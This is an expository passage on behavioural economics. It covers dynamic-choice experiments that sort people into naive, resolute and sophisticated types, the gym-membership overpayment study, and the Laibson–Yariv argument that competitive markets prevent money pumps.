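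This calculation depends on a dollar being worth the same to her whether she is hungry or full, which is plausible for small sums paid much later. Strack and Taubinsky think this assumption nearly holds in experiments by Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, who asked people how much pay they would want for extra work. It does not clearly hold for payments of 100 dollars to students who may be short of cash. Halevy's experiment therefore shows that time invariance often fails, but not how many of his students had the voucher agent's problem.

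Watching who buys a restraint doesn't reliably identify people with inconsistent preferences. An inconsistent person may refuse one to keep her options open, and other people may accept one by mistake.

### Sorting people into types

Experiments with chance offer another way to study how people plan, because the experimenter can control what they learn between choices. Hey and Lotito (2007) used problems like the one that faced the man with the lottery ticket in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*

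A student might prefer 30 pounds for certain to an 80 per cent chance of 50 pounds, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of 50 pounds to a 25 per cent chance of 30 pounds. Suppose she would keep the second preference even if the experimenter slightly improved the 25 per cent lottery. She can take the improved lottery at the outset or go on. If she goes on, she has a 25 per cent chance of reaching a choice between 30 pounds for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 50 pounds.

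| Type | At the outset | If she reaches the later choice | What the problem seems worth at the outset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Goes on | Takes 30 pounds | A 20 per cent chance of 50 pounds |
| Resolute | Goes on | Gambles | A 20 per cent chance of 50 pounds |
| Sophisticated | Takes the improved lottery | Does not reach it | The improved lottery |

Hey and Lotito gave 50 students at the University of York twelve decision trees, with prizes of up to 150 pounds. The students first bid in an auction for the right to play each tree, which revealed how much they valued it, and the experimenters also recorded their choices. Most of the students were naive or resolute, with naive slightly more common, and very few were sophisticated.

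As the table shows, a naive student and a resolute one bid the same amount and start the same way, so only the later choice distinguishes them. That choice is noisy, since Hey and Lotito note that people in experiments answer a repeated question differently roughly 25 to 35 per cent of the time. Their estimates allow for such errors, but the split between naive and resolute students is still less certain than the finding that few were sophisticated.

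A simpler task produced a different mix of types. In Hey and Panaccione (2009), *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, students in Rome divided 40 euros between two possible events with known chances. After learning which event had occurred, they divided the money they had put on it between two further events. Their payoff for the round was the amount they had put on whichever of these occurred. They did this 27 times with different chances, and the experimenters paid them for one round picked at random. Most were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated, and few were naive or myopic. Hey and Panaccione (2011) report the same ordering in the published version, *Dynamic decision making*.

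The experimenters did not observe the students' plans. They inferred each student's type by fitting a model of preferences to the student's choices, so the classification is only as good as the model. Suppose the chances are 60 and 40 per cent at the first stage and, after the likelier event, 70 and 30 per cent at the second. Someone who always divides money in proportion to the chances puts 24 of 40 euros on the likelier event, and then 16.80 of those 24 on the likelier of the next two. A person who maximises expected utility with a logarithmic utility function would make the same choices, so her preferences never shift. She has no inconsistency to deal with and therefore no type, and her choices cannot show whether she planned at all.

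Later experiments leave the probabilities unknown as well. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* rejects the hypothesis that people revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule for more than half of its participants, and sorts those who depart from expected utility into resolute, naive and sophisticated types. In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues ran a similar allocation task with and without real payments.

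None of these tasks involves temptation. A student who keeps to a plan about lotteries does not have to resist a cigarette or a payment available today, so a high share of resolute students in Rome is weak evidence that people would hold on to L on day 10. The experiments are better evidence against the common assumption in economic models that people with shifting preferences are sophisticated.

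### Paying for visits that never happen

Firms can profit from customers who predict their own behaviour badly. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a flat-fee contract at more than 70 dollars a month went 4.3 times a month on average and paid more than 17 dollars a visit, though they could have bought a ten-visit pass for 10 dollars a visit. On average, they gave up about 600 dollars in savings over their whole membership.

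A flat fee might be a sensible precommitment. Once a member has paid it, another visit costs nothing, so she may go on a day when a 10-dollar charge would have kept her at home. A sophisticated person could reasonably pay extra for that, but she would also know roughly how often she would go. In a separate survey, health-club users expected to go about 9.5 times a month, more than twice as often as the members in the study actually went.

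Cancellations also suggest naivety. Monthly members paid more than annual members for the right to leave at any time, yet they were 17 per cent more likely to stay for over a year. Those who did cancel waited an average of 2.3 full months after their last visit. A person who always intends to cancel next week behaves this way, like the agent that puts off a task every day.

DellaVigna and Malmendier favour overconfidence as the explanation for members' wrong forecasts, either about their future self-control or about their future efficiency, such as remembering to cancel. News about free time is a poor explanation on its own, because some members should get good news and others bad, so accurate forecasts would be right on average. However, the wrong forecasts do not prove that anybody's preferences shifted, because a member with consistent preferences could also underestimate how busy she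 would be.

### Why competition stops the pumps

*Safety in Markets* (2007), by the economists David Laibson and Leeat Yariv, argues that competition prevents traders from continually taking money from people who make such mistakes. Laibson and Yariv call a series of trades a Dutch book if it leaves a consumer with strictly less than she started with. They prove that no consumer makes the trades in a Dutch book when competitive markets are in equilibrium and preferences are time-separable, so that what a consumer has on one date does not affect how much she values goods on another. The result holds even if consumers' preferences shift over time, and whatever they believe about their own future behaviour.

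The voucher pumps show how competition does this. Suppose that many traders buy and sell vouchers and none of them minds waiting a day. On day 10 the original seller offers to swap S for the agent's L plus a fee of 0.5, which would leave the agent with 7.5 units. A rival can offer 9 units in cash for L and make a profit of 1 when L pays out the next day. Another can offer 9.5, and competition pushes the price towards 10.

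An agent that bought L for 0.5 on day 0 therefore sells it for about 10. The seller who expected to get L back has exchanged a voucher worth 10 for one worth 8 and a fee of 0.5, a loss of 1.5 units. A seller who foresaw this would not make the first offer. The pump that charges to withdraw an offer also fails. On day 0 a sophisticated agent holding L expects to sell it for 10 units on day 10, which it values at 0.7 × 10 = 7. This is as good as keeping L, so the agent won't pay 0.4 to prevent the sale.

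We can state a simplified version of the argument for any number of trades. Let p be a list of positive prices, one for each dated good, and let z₁, z₂, …, zₙ be the consumer's trades, each listing what she gains and gives up. At market prices she gives up exactly as much value as she gets, so p · zᵢ = 0 for every trade. Adding them up gives

p · (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) = 0.

If she ended up with less of some good and no more of any other, this total would be negative. So she cannot have been pumped, whatever her preferences were when she made each trade.

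The calculation requires that everyone trade at the same prices and that the relative prices of the dated goods stay the same between trades. A monopolist can break the first condition by charging each customer a different price, as the seller in the voucher pumps did.

A gym member, unlike a voucher holder, cannot sell the visits she doesn't use. If she could, brokers would buy them and sell them to people without a membership, and she would get back some of her 70 dollars. She also buys the membership before she knows how often she will go, so a membership and a pass are different goods at the time of purchase, even if they turn out to provide the same 4.3 visits. She has paid for access that she overestimated her use of. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because she has not made a series of trades that brings her back to where she started with less money.

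Competition among gyms might not help her much either. It can lower the fee until gyms make no unusual profit, but the flat fee may survive because customers who expect to go 9.5 times a month think it is a good deal. A gym that told them they overestimate their visits would risk losing them to the ten-visit pass. What infrequent visitors overpay could then go towards better equipment or cheaper membership for everyone, including daily visitors.

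Under the theorem, an inconsistent consumer can also defeat her own plans while trading at fair prices. Suppose she saves for retirement but, each time she is tempted, borrows against her savings at the market rate of interest. No lender has used her as a money pump, since she received full value for everything she gave up. But she may reach retirement with nothing saved, which is what she opened the account to prevent.
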